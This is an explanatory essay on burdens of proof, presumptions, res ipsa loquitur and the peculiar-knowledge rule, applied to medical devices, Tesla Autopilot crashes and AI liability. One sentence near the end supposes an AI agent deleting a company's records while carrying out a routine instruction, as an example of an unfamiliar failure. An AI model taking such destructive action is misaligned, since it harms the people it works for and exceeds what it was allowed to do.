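# Evidence disclosure orders and presumptions against parties that hold the technical evidence

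## Burdens of proof, presumptions and disclosure orders

A burden of proof is a legal rule that fixes in advance which party loses if the evidence fails to settle a question of fact. It allows a court to decide a case even when the facts remain uncertain. Courts usually start by placing the burden on whoever asserts the fact. This causes problems when the other side has all the evidence, so legislatures and judges have developed several rules for that situation.

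In an invented case, a woman with diabetes wears an insulin pump. One night it delivers several times her usual dose, leaving her with lasting injuries. She believes the pump's software released the insulin without a command. The maker believes she pressed the wrong buttons while half asleep. The pump logged every button press and dose, but it sent the log encrypted to the maker's servers, and only the maker can read it. Here the maker is the holder, the party that controls the technical evidence, and the patient is the challenger, the party that disputes the holder's position without controlling the evidence.

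Section 500 of the California Evidence Code states the usual rule that a party must prove each fact essential to its claim or defence, so the patient must prove the malfunction. She can show that she received an overdose and that she remembers pressing nothing, but she would have much the same evidence if she had pressed the button by mistake while half asleep. If the pump did malfunction, the log would show it, but a court that never sees the log stays in doubt. In the House of Lords case *In re B (Children)* (2008), Lord Hoffmann said, "There is no room for a finding that it might have happened." If the party with the burden of proof fails to discharge it, the court treats the fact as not having happened. The patient's claim would therefore fail even though the pump had malfunctioned.

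### Persuasion, production and the standard of proof

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker of a fact, and the party bearing it loses if the decision-maker remains unconvinced once all the evidence is in. The burden of production comes earlier and is much lighter. It requires a party to offer some evidence on a point before the other side has to answer it, and a judge can rule against a party that offers none.

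Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (2009), use a contract dispute to illustrate the burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion. A man who sues on a contract must produce evidence that he made an offer and that the defendant accepted it, and he must ultimately persuade the court of both facts. If she replies that she was insane when she accepted, she bears both burdens on that point. She loses the point at once if she produces no evidence of insanity, and at the end of the case if her evidence only balances his. In a murder trial, the two burdens fall on different sides, because the defence must produce some evidence of self-defence and the prosecution must then prove that the killing was not in self-defence.

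The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be before treating a fact as proved. Ordinary civil cases use the "preponderance of the evidence" or "balance of probabilities", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) expresses as a probability above 0.5. The entry puts the intermediate American standard of "clear and convincing evidence" at roughly 0.75 to 0.8, and gives 0.95 as a possible figure for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

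Each of these settings can change the result for the patient. If the evidence makes a malfunction 60% probable, she wins under the ordinary civil standard but loses under the clear and convincing standard. If she bears the burden of production and her only evidence is the overdose, a judge may end the case before the maker has opened the log. If that burden moves to the maker, the maker must produce evidence, such as the log or an engineer's testimony, or lose the point. If the burden of persuasion moves as well, the maker also loses if its evidence leaves the court unsure.

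This last change looks trivial on a strictly numerical view. Under a 0.5 threshold, the burden of persuasion matters only when the probabilities are exactly equal, and Lord Leggatt, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, found it hard to imagine ever concluding that they were. In *Some Questions of Proof and Probability* (2023), he reported finding only one case in which a tribunal said it relied on the burden because the probabilities were equal.

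But a court with almost no evidence has little basis for putting the probability at exactly 50%. Prakken and Sartor's account allows for this uncertainty. When a party fails to meet its burden, the fact-finder is not convinced that the statement is true, but need not be convinced that it is false. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) formalises the same idea in a model where allocating the burden can produce a single outcome when conflicting arguments would otherwise leave the matter undecided. The allocation also matters more under a stricter standard of proof. At a threshold of 0.75, the patient needs a probability of malfunction above 75% if she bears the burden, while the maker needs one below 25% if it bears the burden. If the probability is between 25% and 75%, the party without the burden wins.

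The burden also affects what the parties choose to reveal. Prakken and Sartor say a party has a "tactical burden" when it will probably lose if no more evidence is presented. No statute assigns this burden, and it can shift between the parties many times during a trial. A maker with a damaging log is under no such pressure to disclose it while the patient has little evidence. Gordon and Walton, in *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010), discuss a related model of legal argument as a dialogue, in which the burden of proof limits the moves the parties may make and determines who has won when the dialogue ends.

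### From disclosure to reversal

The mildest remedy leaves every burden where it was and tries to get the evidence into court. A disclosure order is a binding order by a court that a party hand over specified evidence. If the maker complies, the log may well settle the matter. If nothing arrives, the patient still loses, unless some further rule penalises the maker's silence. (The EU Product Liability Directive of 2024 couples disclosure to a presumption for this reason.)

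A disclosure order also produces only the evidence that the holder finds and admits to having. In 2019 a Tesla Model S, allegedly running on the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system, crashed in Key Largo, Florida, where a couple stood beside their parked car. Local 10's *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case* (2025) reported that the crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The Spokesman-Review described a prolonged battle over the crash data, which Tesla repeatedly denied having and a hacker working for the plaintiffs eventually recovered. Tesla said that it had made a mistake and had not thought the data was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash*. Most challengers could not count on finding an expert able to recover such data. The jury put 67%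 of the responsibility on the driver and 33% on Tesla, and the judgment against the company came to more than $42 million in compensatory and $200 million in punitive damages, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) recorded. Tesla's lawyers said they would appeal.

A permitted inference goes a step further. The California Evidence Code (2009) defines an inference as a deduction that a person may logically and reasonably draw from established facts. A jury might infer a malfunction from the overdose, the patient's years of correct use and the absence of any other explanation, but it might also decline to. An adverse inference, the conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party that withheld or destroyed it, is usually optional in the same way. If neither side offers more evidence, either can lose, and the patient still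 has to persuade the jury.

A presumption takes away that freedom. Once the patient proves one fact, the basic fact, the court must treat another, the presumed fact, as true unless the maker rebuts it. Suppose a statute made an unprogrammed dose the basic fact and a malfunction the presumed fact. If the patient proved the dose from hospital records and the maker offered no evidence, the court would have to find a malfunction. Under Rule 301 of the Idaho Rules of Evidence, if the opposing party produces nothing, the presumed fact "must be deemed proved".

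When the burden is reversed, the patient does not have to prove a basic fact. The maker must prove from the start that the pump worked, and the patient must prove only the rest of her case, such as her injury. The table compares the tools on one question, whether the pump malfunctioned.

| Tool | What the patient must establish first | Who loses if no further evidence arrives | Who loses if the maker answers and doubt remains |
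|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | The malfunction itself | Patient | Patient |
| Disclosure order | Grounds for the order | Patient, unless the law penalises non-compliance | Patient |
| Permitted inference | Facts that make the inference reasonable | Either: the fact-finder may draw it or not | Patient |
| Presumption shifting production | The basic fact | Maker | Patient |
| Presumption shifting persuasion | The basic fact | Maker | Maker |
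| Reversal of the burden | Nothing on this point | Maker | Maker |

### Two kinds of presumption

The two presumptions in the table give the same result against a maker that offers no evidence, and statutes often use the same word for both. They differ once the maker responds with evidence, for example by calling an engineer who testifies that the pump cannot release insulin without a button press.

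If the presumption shifts only the burden of production, that testimony may be enough to remove it. Under Section 604 of the California Evidence Code, the maker needs evidence that "would support a finding" of no malfunction. The court then decides the question without regard to the presumption, and the patient has to persuade it. American lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" theory. The committee that drafted the federal rule on presumptions thought this effect too slight, because the presumption disappears even if nobody believes the engineer, and proposed that a presumption should shift the burden of persuasion. The House of Representatives preferred a compromise in which the presumption survived as a kind of evidence for the jury to weigh. The Senate objected that a presumption is a way of dealing with evidence, not evidence itself, and noted that California had repealed a similar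 rule after 93 troublesome years. The Senate's view prevailed, and Rule 301 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, enacted in 1975, shifts the burden of production but leaves the burden of persuasion with the party that originally had it, unless a federal statute or another of the rules provides otherwise.

This helps a challenger less than it seems to, because a company with its own engineers can usually find one to testify. But the patient's lawyer can then question that witness, and the facts behind the presumption keep whatever weight they had as evidence. *More on Presumptions and Burdens of Proof* (Prakken and Sartor, 2008) gives an Italian example. Tax law presumes that a sale of real estate between spouses is really a gift. If a husband proves that his wife paid him the full price, the legal presumption drops out, but the tax office can still argue that married couples more often give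 each other things than sell them. Similarly, an unprogrammed dose remains some evidence of a faulty pump after the presumption drops out.

The stronger kind of presumption remains in force after the maker's engineer testifies. North Dakota's Rule 301 (2014) requires the party facing a presumption to prove that the presumed fact is more probably false than true, so a court that finds the engineer plausible but not convincing must still decide against the maker. California has both kinds and reserves the stronger for presumptions that serve a public policy beyond deciding the case at hand, such as the stability of titles to property. Prakken and Sartor conclude that the choice between the two is largely a matter of legal policy, which logic cannot settle.

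American courts once treated it as a constitutional matter too. According to the notes to the federal rule, the Supreme Court in 1910 upheld a Mississippi statute that made an injury from a running train prima facie evidence of the railroad's negligence, because the railroad had only to produce some evidence in reply. In 1929 the Court struck down a Georgia statute that made the railroad prove its own care, finding no rational connection between a mere collision at a crossing and anyone's negligence. The drafters of the federal rule found the two decisions confusing. They pointed out that Georgia could have reversed the burden openly by making the railroad's care a defence for the railroad to prove. They thought that a 1959 decision, which let North Dakota require a life insurer to prove suicide, had removed any doubt about such rules in civil cases.

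### Evidence as odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a missing log could matter. In its odds form it reads:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The prior odds are the ratio of the probabilities of two explanations before considering the new evidence, and the posterior odds are that ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the first explanation is true than if the second is.

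Suppose that, based on past incidents, the odds that an overdose was caused by a malfunction rather than a patient's mistake are 1 to 3, a probability of 25% if these are the only two explanations. A nurse then testifies that the pump was showing an error code. Such codes appear in 60% of malfunctions and in 10% of overdoses that patients cause themselves. The likelihood ratio is 60/10 = 6, so the posterior odds are 1/3 × 6 = 2, or 2 to 1. The probability of a malfunction is now about 67%, which meets the ordinary civil standard but not the clear and convincing standard.

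The overdose has a likelihood ratio of 1 because both explanations account for it equally well, so it does not change the odds. A log with no button press would have a very high ratio. Withholding the log also has a ratio, which depends on how much more likely a maker is to withhold a damaging log than a harmless one.

Judges distrust this sort of arithmetic. The English Court of Appeal has called percentages for past events "pseudo-mathematical". Leggatt thinks such probabilities are meaningful but would still avoid numbers in most judgments because there is rarely a rational basis for them. Judges can still use numbers to catch mistakes. In a case he describes about a baby's oxygen supply, the judge supposed, for illustration, a 55% chance that someone had turned off the tap and a 60% chance that, if so, a student nurse had done it by accident. Deciding the two questions one after the other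 would have produced a finding against the nurse, although the combined probability was only 33%.

A high probability may not be enough either. A challenger without the log may have little to offer except statistics. Leggatt polled his audience on a similar case, in which a blue bus runs someone down and the only evidence of whose bus it was is that the defendant operates 80% of the blue buses in town. About two thirds of those who answered thought this was sufficient proof, and one third did not. One explanation for the reluctance, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Dale Nance, is that a verdict should rest on reasonably complete evidence, so a defendant should not be liable when evidence one would expect to see is missing. This objection is fair when the claimant could have looked harder, but much weaker when the defendant has the missing evidence.

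### Courts and regulators

All of this concerns past events, such as whether the pump malfunctioned, and the court must decide whether they happened. Lord Diplock stated the rule for past facts in *Mallett v McMonagle* (1970): "Anything that is more probable than not it treats as certain." When courts assess future losses, however, they estimate chances. Hamer notes in *'Chance Would Be a Fine Thing'* (1999) that a claimant can recover part of a future loss even where it is less than probable. The estimate usually affects the size of the award.

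A regulator deciding whether the maker may sell the pump is mainly concerned with future risk. "More probable than not" is a poor test for that, because it would allow a pump with a 40% chance of being dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more general test, under which a decision should go against a party when the odds against it exceed the harm of wrongly deciding against it divided by the harm of wrongly deciding in its favour. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as civil courts generally assume, the threshold is a probability of 50%. If approving a dangerous pump is 99 times as bad as keeping a safe one off the market, it makes sense to refuse approval once the chance of danger exceeds 1%.

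A regulator also has options that a court lacks. It can postpone the decision, approve the pump for a few hospitals, or send the maker an information request, which is a demand for documents or data under the regulator's statutory powers. It often has to judge a safety claim, which is a developer's statement, with supporting argument and evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low. The pump's maker might claim that unprompted doses will occur less than once in ten million days of use, and support the figure with test records and an analysis of the software. An AI developer might make the same kind of claim about a model it wants to release.

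If the maker stays silent, the kind of regulation determines who loses. When the maker needs approval before it can sell, an unsupported safety claim keeps the pump off the market, so the maker in effect already bears the burden of persuasion. When the maker may sell until the regulator proves a danger, the regulator, like the patient, needs evidence that the maker holds.

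## Res ipsa loquitur, or inferring negligence from the accident itself

Res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", is a rule in the law of negligence, under which people must pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. It lets a court infer carelessness from the accident itself when the injured person cannot say what went wrong. The injured person can invoke the rule without any documents from the party that holds the technical evidence.

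### The barrel and the sugar

In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a window above Boadle's shop in Liverpool and struck Byrne as he walked along the street. Byrne remembered nothing of the blow. A witness had seen the barrel falling but did not know why it fell, and nobody from the shop gave evidence. The trial judge dismissed the claim because he saw no evidence of negligence. On appeal to the Court of Exchequer, Boadle's lawyer argued that his client's men might have been lowering the barrel with the utmost care, and that a claimant with a defective case could not force a defendant to explain himself.

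The judges found for Byrne and awarded him £50. Chief Baron Pollock reasoned that a barrel could not roll out of a warehouse without some negligence, and he thought it "preposterous" to make the injured man call witnesses from the warehouse to prove it. Baron Bramwell had remarked during the argument that Byrne had no means of knowing the cause, while Boadle, who knew it, "does not think fit to tell the jury". Pollock's reason is about how barrels come to fall, so it would hold even if Boadle knew no more than Byrne, whereas Bramwell's depends on Boadle knowing more. Much of the later trouble with the rule comes from treating these two reasons as one.

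Two years later, six bags of sugar fell on a customs officer as he walked through the London docks. The trial judge directed a verdict for the dock company, but the Court of Exchequer ordered a new trial. The company appealed, and the Exchequer Chamber set out the classic test in *Scott v The London and St. Katherine Docks Company* (1865). The thing that did the harm must have been under the management of the defendant or his servants, and the accident must be one that does not ordinarily happen if those in charge use proper care. The accident is then reasonable evidence of carelessness, "in the absence of explanation by the defendants". During argument, Mr Justice Blackburn illustrated the idea by suggesting that a ship sinking in dock points to carelessness more than a ship sinking at sea, where the crew may well have been careful.

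The judges agreed on the test but disagreed about how it applied to the facts. Chief Justice Erle, who delivered the test, and one colleague dissented because they could find no reasonable evidence of negligence in the trial judge's notes. The other four judges found such evidence, and the case went to a new trial.

### The unconscious patient

In October 1939 Joseph Ybarra went into a California hospital to have his appendix removed. He later testified that the anaesthetist had laid him back against two hard objects at the top of his shoulders before putting him under. He woke with a sharp pain near his right shoulder, and later developed paralysis and muscle wasting. One doctor who examined him blamed pressure or strain, and another also thought the cause was injury, not disease. Ybarra sued the doctors, the nurses and the hospital's owner. The trial court dismissed the case because he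 could not identify who had hurt him or what had caused the injury.

In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) the Supreme Court of California started from three conditions for inferring negligence that American courts had by then drawn from the English cases. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily does not occur without someone's negligence, something in the defendant's exclusive control must have caused it, and the claimant must not have contributed to it. The claimant's shoulder was injured while he was unconscious for an appendix operation, which satisfied the first and third conditions. Exclusive control was harder to establish because no single defendant had controlled everything that touched him. The court reasoned that each defendant, or that defendant's employees, had controlled some of it at some time, and that this placed "the burden of initial explanation" on all of them. It limited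 the holding to patients who suffer unusual injuries while unconscious and under treatment.

Critics object that this is no longer an inference. *Res Ipsa Loquitur*, a set of teaching notes from Lewis & Clark Law School, separates two steps. The facts must make it more likely than not that someone was negligent, and then more likely than not that this defendant was. Ybarra's evidence satisfied only the first step. If exactly one of the two doctors, the anaesthetist and the two nurses was careless, and no evidence points to any one of them, the average probability that each was careless is 20%. The surgeon and the hospital's owner may also be liable for other people's mistakes, which makes their liability more probable, but a nurse is liable only for her own.

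The court's main reason was closer to Bramwell's than to Pollock's. Without the rule, it said, a patient could recover only if the staff chose to name the person at fault. Requiring every defendant to explain put pressure on whoever knew what had happened, but it risked holding someone liable who knew nothing. *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949), the later appeal, records that after a second trial, without a jury, the judge found against every defendant.

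### Permitted inference or shifted burden

Lawyers have never quite agreed on what the rule does once it applies. The law reporter's summary of *Byrne* put on Boadle the burden of proving that his negligence had not caused the accident. The judgment in *Scott* refers only to "reasonable evidence". Under the general American rule, according to Kaye's *Probability Theory Meets Res Ipsa Loquitur* (1979), the jury may infer negligence but does not have to. In California, the rule creates a presumption that affects the burden of producing evidence, as Wilkinson explains in the *Daily Journal*, so the defendant must produce evidence to disprove or explain the negligence. Some courts have gone further and written that the "burden of proof" shifts, "perhaps unguardedly" according to a 1929 article quoted in *The Law of Falling Objects* (2007). *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) also describes the rule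 this way, with the defendant having to show that she acted with adequate care.

As with the insulin pump, the difference matters when the defendant answers and the jury remains unsure. Boadle would then lose only if the rule shifted the burden of persuasion. *Ybarra* is hard to place on this scale. The same court later said that *Ybarra* had not been about where the burden of proof lay, but that its effect was to let the patient make out a case against the whole group (*Summers v. Tice*, 1948, quoted in *Oldis v. La Societe Francaise De Bienfaisance Mutuelle*).

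Kahn and Lopatka, in *Res Ipsa Loquitur*, doubt that the rule adds much. They argue that in practice it lets jurors rely on circumstantial evidence, which standard jury instructions already allow. That seems right for the weak version of the rule. A presumption does more, because it stops a jury from finding for a defendant who offers no rebuttal.

The leading American formulations no longer require exclusive control. Courts had already stretched that requirement to cover bottlers whose bottles burst after delivery to a shop, provided that nothing had changed the bottle since. The second edition of the Restatement of Torts (1965), an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, required evidence that "sufficiently eliminated" other responsible causes. The third edition requires that accidents of this type ordinarily happen because of negligence by a class of actors, and that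 the defendant be the relevant member of that class. This test suits modern products better. The diabetic patient was wearing her insulin pump when it released the overdose, so its maker did not control it, but the maker may still belong to the class whose carelessness usually causes such overdoses. But a claim may then rest on statistics about a class, with little to connect this defendant to the accident, which is the worry behind the blue bus example.

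### What an accident proves

Kaye's article argues that the phrase "ordinarily does not occur in the absence of negligence" is misleading. He compared two decisions of the Oregon Supreme Court. In *Brannon v. Wood*, a man came out of chest surgery paralysed from the waist down, and the court refused to apply the rule because nobody had shown that negligence was the more likely cause. In *Dacus v. Miller*, an ear operation left a patient with partial facial paralysis. An expert testified that this would not ordinarily happen with due care, and the court considered this enough to apply the rule. But the expert had said only that the injury is rare when surgeons are careful, which does not by itself show that negligence was the more likely cause. The injury may also be rare when surgeons are careless, and careful surgeons may perform nearly all the operations.

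The odds form of Bayes' rule shows the gap. Suppose that 1% of operators of some machine are careless, and that the accident happens once in 1,000 uses with carelessness and once in 100,000 with care. The likelihood ratio is 100, which sounds damning. The prior odds of carelessness, though, are 1 to 99:

*posterior odds = 1/99 × 100 ≈ 1.01*

The probability that the operator was careless is about 50%, and counting accidents gives the same answer. In ten million uses, careless operators account for 100,000 uses and 100 accidents, while careful operators account for 9,900,000 uses and 99 accidents. About half of the accidents therefore involve a careful operator, even though such an accident "does not ordinarily happen" with proper care.

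The likelihood ratio must exceed the prior odds that the operator was careful, here 99 to 1, before negligence becomes more probable than not. Kaye recommended telling juries that the accident must be much more likely with negligence than without it, unless the claimant had no access to better evidence and the defendant offered none. He conceded that no such phrase works in every case, because the ratio required depends on how common carelessness was to begin with.

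Courts seldom know that figure. The table shows the probability of carelessness for other values that might look equally reasonable to a judge.

| Share of operators who are careless | Likelihood ratio 20 | Likelihood ratio 100 | Likelihood ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 5% | 51% | 84% | 98% |

With a likelihood ratio of 100, the claimant's case is very weak if the base rate is 0.1% but strong if it is 5%. A judge who applies the rule on "common experience" is guessing at both the base rate and the likelihood ratio. For barrels the guess is fairly safe, because careful handlers almost never drop them on passers-by. It is much less safe in a trade with high standards, where a rare accident may be one of the few that still happen despite care.

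A court can sometimes avoid using the base rate. Kaye imagines a former accident investigator who testifies that 60% of light-aircraft crashes in good weather happened because the pilot ran out of fuel. That figure is already a proportion of crashes, so it gives the probability of negligence directly. Calculating such a figure requires data from investigations of similar accidents.

The parties' conduct can also change the odds of negligence. Kaye argues that the inference weakens if the claimant could have found direct evidence but offers none, because people usually produce evidence that helps them. It strengthens if the defendant has better access to the evidence and stays silent. To put Bramwell's argument in numbers, suppose careless operators refuse to explain an accident three times as often as careful ones. Silence then raises the odds in the worked example from about 1 to about 3,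 and the probability from 50% to 75%. Kaye thought that modern pre-trial disclosure would leave few defendants with such an advantage, but the fight over Tesla's crash data in the Key Largo case makes that view harder to hold.

He also allowed that the rule could be used as an incentive to create evidence, which does not depend on negligence being probable. Even if aircraft often crashed despite reasonable care, a court might permit the inference to encourage airlines to install recorders that could survive a crash. Some findings of negligence would then be wrong.

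### Software, vehicles and AI

In December 2017, a self-driving car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, began to change lanes in San Francisco at twelve miles per hour, then aborted the lane change and clipped Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had moved into the gap. Police blamed Nilsson in their report. He sued, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. Casey (2019) uses the case in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* to argue that negligence law can cope with such complex machines, contrary to the common view. He says nobody has to find the faulty line of code, because fault can rest on circumstantial evidence and modern vehicles record their accidents in detail.

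He is right that a claimant need not explain the software. But a court that has the log can often see what the car did, so it hardly needs a special inference. A claimant whose opponent keeps the log is in Byrne's position. *Acting with AI* (2026) therefore proposes that poor, alterable or selectively kept records should count as evidence of a design defect and can shift the burden to the party best placed to preserve them. This would create an incentive much like the one in Kaye's discussion of flight recorders.

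*Law Proofing the Future* reports that the rule proved useful in the mass litigation over sudden acceleration in Toyota vehicles. The recent Autopilot cases have proceeded on other grounds. According to Marquette University Law School, the judge in the Key Largo case ruled before trial that the plaintiffs could argue a design defect, partly because drivers could switch Autopilot on where it was not designed to operate. *Miller v Averett* (2026), in the New York Supreme Court, Kings County, concerned a head-on collision that killed the occupants of both cars. Fire had destroyed the Tesla's event recorder, and Tesla argued that the plaintiff therefore had no data to support a claim of system failure. She replied that Tesla had not yet produced the data, photographs and videos that the car had stored. The judge applied ordinary pleading rules and refused to dismiss the case.

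Res ipsa loquitur would probably not have helped her much. Tesla presented evidence that the Tesla's driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.25% and was travelling at 99 miles per hour or more, although her expert denied that the speeding car on the video was the driver's. A head-on collision ordinarily suggests that a driver was at fault, so a plaintiff needs evidence beyond the crash itself to attribute it to Autopilot.

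In medicine, Bartlett's *Clinical Negligence in an Age of Machine Learning* (2024) suggests that the rule might help patients prove negligence when diagnostic software is opaque, but expects it to depend heavily on judicial discretion and to leave some patients without a remedy. By contrast, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues non-binding statements on law and technology, concluded in August 2026 that ordinary negligence principles can deal with harm from AI. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce considers proving causation through an opaque system not a fundamentally harder problem than those the courts already handle.

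### "Ordinarily" for a new technology

That confidence is not enough to estimate the probability of carelessness after an accident. Suppose careful developers have run a new kind of system 10,000 times without an accident. At the usual 95% level, this is compatible with an accident rate as high as 3 in 10,000. If careless development leads to an accident once in 1,000 uses, the likelihood ratio could be as low as 3.3 or far above 100. With a 1% base rate of carelessness, the probability of carelessness after an accident could then be anything from about 3% upwards. The base rate also means little when only a handful of companies build such systems.

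It may also be unclear what proper care would have been. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that autonomy obscures both the standard of care and foreseeability, since a user can say the instructions were lawful and a developer can say the tool was general-purpose. One approach is to compare the machine with the person it replaces. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) defends this approach for autonomous vehicles, arguing that people reasonably expect the same level of safety from a machine as from a human doing the same task. The comparison gives "ordinarily" some meaning, because everyone knows that attentive drivers do not hit stationary cars in daylight. But it identifies bad driving better than careless engineering, since a carefully built system may have fewer accidents than people do and still make a few mistakes that no person would. Product liability can avoid the question of negligence, as the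 EU's 2024 directive does by presuming a defect from an obvious malfunction.

Res ipsa loquitur has a fairly clear meaning when an AI system does a familiar job and fails in a familiar way. If the failure is unfamiliar, such as an agent deleting a company's records while carrying out a routine instruction, a court that says such accidents do not ordinarily happen without negligence may only be expressing surprise.

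Experience can change that quickly, because one system may serve millions of people. At the rates in the worked example, ten million uses would produce about 100 accidents if the developer was careful and about 10,000 if it was careless. Someone would be hurt either way, so a single claimant is weak evidence of carelessness. The total number of accidents would show whether the developer was careless, and the developer is usually the party that has this figure.

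## The peculiar-knowledge rule

Under the peculiar-knowledge rule, a court can make a party prove a disputed fact if only that party knows the truth about it, even when the other side would normally have the burden of proof. Courts seldom apply the rule literally. If they did so in the diabetic patient's claim, the maker would have to prove that its pump had worked, because only the maker can read the log.

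### From game laws to lost freight

The phrase goes back to Mr Justice Bayley's judgment in *R v Turner* (1816), a prosecution for possessing game without a legal qualification. The game laws recognised about ten qualifications, some of which depended on title to land or on the proper appointment of a gamekeeper. A prosecutor would have needed a long inquiry to rule them all out. The accused needed to prove only one, so the court left the proof to him. Judges and textbook writers were still repeating Bayley's words when the English Court of Appeal re-examined them in *R v Edwards* (1974).

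The rule soon reached America, in *State v. Morrison* (1831). Catharine Morrison, tried in North Carolina for selling spirits by the small measure without a licence, argued that the state had to prove she had none. Judge Ruffin of the state's Supreme Court relied on *Turner* and thought her case plainer still, because a licence is a single document that the seller must have if it exists. He wrote that failing to produce it was proof, by "all experience of the motives and actions of men", that it did not exist.

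Ruffin's argument is about evidence as much as fairness. Suppose 99% of licensed sellers would show their licence to avoid a conviction. Then 1% of licensed sellers and all unlicensed sellers would fail to show one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of the seller being unlicensed. The inference is this strong because producing a licence is very easy.

The English treatise writer Best gave a more practical reason. The party with the evidence can end the dispute at once by producing it, while putting the proof on the other side causes expense and delay. North Carolina judges applied the same thinking to freight. In 1912 a load of horses and mules left Kentucky in good health, travelled over four railroads and arrived in very bad condition. Two soon died and another went blind. The owners could not say where the harm had happened, but the court let their claim go to a jury, reasoning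 that a carrier that receives goods in good condition must show it passed them on in the same condition.

The rule can also help the carrier. A few years later an express company delivered a sealed bag of money to a hosiery firm, which said that $730 in notes was missing. The trial judge put the burden on the company. A higher court ordered a new trial because nobody from the company had been present when the firm opened the bag, so only the firm knew what was in it then. The company knew more about what had happened to the bag on the way, so in a dispute like this one, which party knows more depends on the fact at issue.

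These decisions are also imprecise about which burden moves. The livestock decision relied on an earlier US Supreme Court case that put only the burden of production on the party with the knowledge. Other cases moved the burden of persuasion.

### Why knowledge is not enough

A lawsuit usually concerns something the defendant did, and people tend to know more about their own conduct than anyone else does. A driver knows whether he was looking at his phone, and an employer knows why it dismissed someone. If the burden of proof depended only on who knew more, most defendants would bear it, and a claimant with no evidence could force a stranger to disprove an accusation. American claimants bear the burden even in job discrimination and securities fraud cases, where much depends on what the defendant was thinking.

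Courts therefore look for more than peculiar knowledge. Morrison was relying on an exception to a general ban, and the livestock owners had already shown that their animals were healthy when they set out. Courts also consider whether the challenger could have found the answer another way. In another North Carolina case, the owners of walnut logs wanted the merchant who had sold them in Glasgow to prove that the price was not too low. The court refused because anyone could find out market prices in a great commercial port.

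Errington Edwards tried a similar argument after his conviction for selling alcohol without a licence in Brixton. *Rex v Oliver* (1944) had justified making the defendant prove he had a licence on the ground that this fact was peculiarly within his own knowledge. Edwards's lawyer pointed out that the police could have checked a public register of licences. The Court of Appeal thought this argument had considerable merit if the rule really depended on knowledge. But it asked whether the judge or the jury would decide who knew what, and on what evidence, and found no reported case since 1816 that answered these questions. It dismissed the appeal. The summary of *Regina v Edwards* records that the court based the exception on the wording of the statute, regardless of what the defendant knew, and held that the burden of persuasion moved to him.

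### The railroad and the school

American lawyers often take the rule from a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. New York, New Haven & Hartford Railroad Co.* (1957). In 1944 the government ordered freight cars of a certain length, received longer ones and paid the rates for those. A wartime rule allowed such charges only if the carrier could not supply the size ordered. Government auditors later decided that the railroad had overcharged by $1,025.26 and deducted that amount from a 1950 bill, and the railroad sued. The Court held that the railroad had to prove its charges correct. In the footnote, the Court added that, in fairness, a litigant does not ordinarily have to prove "facts peculiarly within the knowledge of his adversary".

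The Court decided the case on a different basis. Before 1940 the government could refuse to pay a railroad's bill until the railroad had justified it. During the Depression, railroads in financial trouble asked to be paid first and audited afterwards, and proposed terms that put the government at no extra risk. The Court read the 1940 statute as keeping to those terms. The railroad was also the party suing for money, so on the Court's view of the dispute the usual rule gave the same result. The railroad even denied knowing anything about the available cars that the government did not.

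The usual rule and the knowledge rule gave opposite results in *Schaffer v. Weast*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2005. Federal law requires American school districts to write an education plan for each disabled child, and parents can challenge the plan at a hearing. Brian Schaffer's parents thought the plan from Montgomery County, Maryland, did not offer him small enough classes, so they sent him to a private school and claimed the cost. An administrative judge heard three days of evidence, put the burden of proof on the parents and ruled against them. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge found the evidence exactly balanced, the kind of tie that Lord Leggatt found so hard to imagine, and ruled for the parents.

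The Supreme Court put the burden on the parents by six votes to two. Justice O'Connor called the argument from peculiar knowledge their most plausible one, but quoted an 1832 decision saying that the rule is "far from being universal". Parents can inspect all the school's records on their child and obtain an independent evaluation at public expense, and they may recover their lawyers' fees if they win. She thought these rights left the school with no unique advantage in information. Justice Stevens joined her partly because he would presume that school officials do their work properly.

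Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, answered that most parents lack the expertise to mount an effective case against the district. She also thought the burden changes how schools behave. Montgomery County had offered Brian a suitable plan only after the lower court put the burden on the district. Justice Breyer, who also dissented, would have left the choice to the states. Several already put the burden on schools, and he saw no sign that the variation had caused harm.

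O'Connor's reasoning depends on the challenger having access to the evidence. The Schaffers could see the school's file and have an expert examine it. The pump patient has no log, and without one her own expert could do little. *Schaffer* therefore supports giving challengers the evidence more strongly than it supports leaving the burden on those who cannot get it.

### Germany's secondary burden of allegation

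German courts have an intermediate form of the rule. Normally a defendant in a German civil case can simply deny an allegation, and the claimant must then prove it. Under the secondary burden of allegation (*sekundäre Darlegungslast*), a bare denial is not enough. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) set out the conditions in *VI ZR 252/19* (2020). The claimant must have no closer knowledge of the facts and no way of investigating further, while the defendant knows all the essential facts and can easily and reasonably give details. In that case, the court also relied on concrete indications that the allegation was true.

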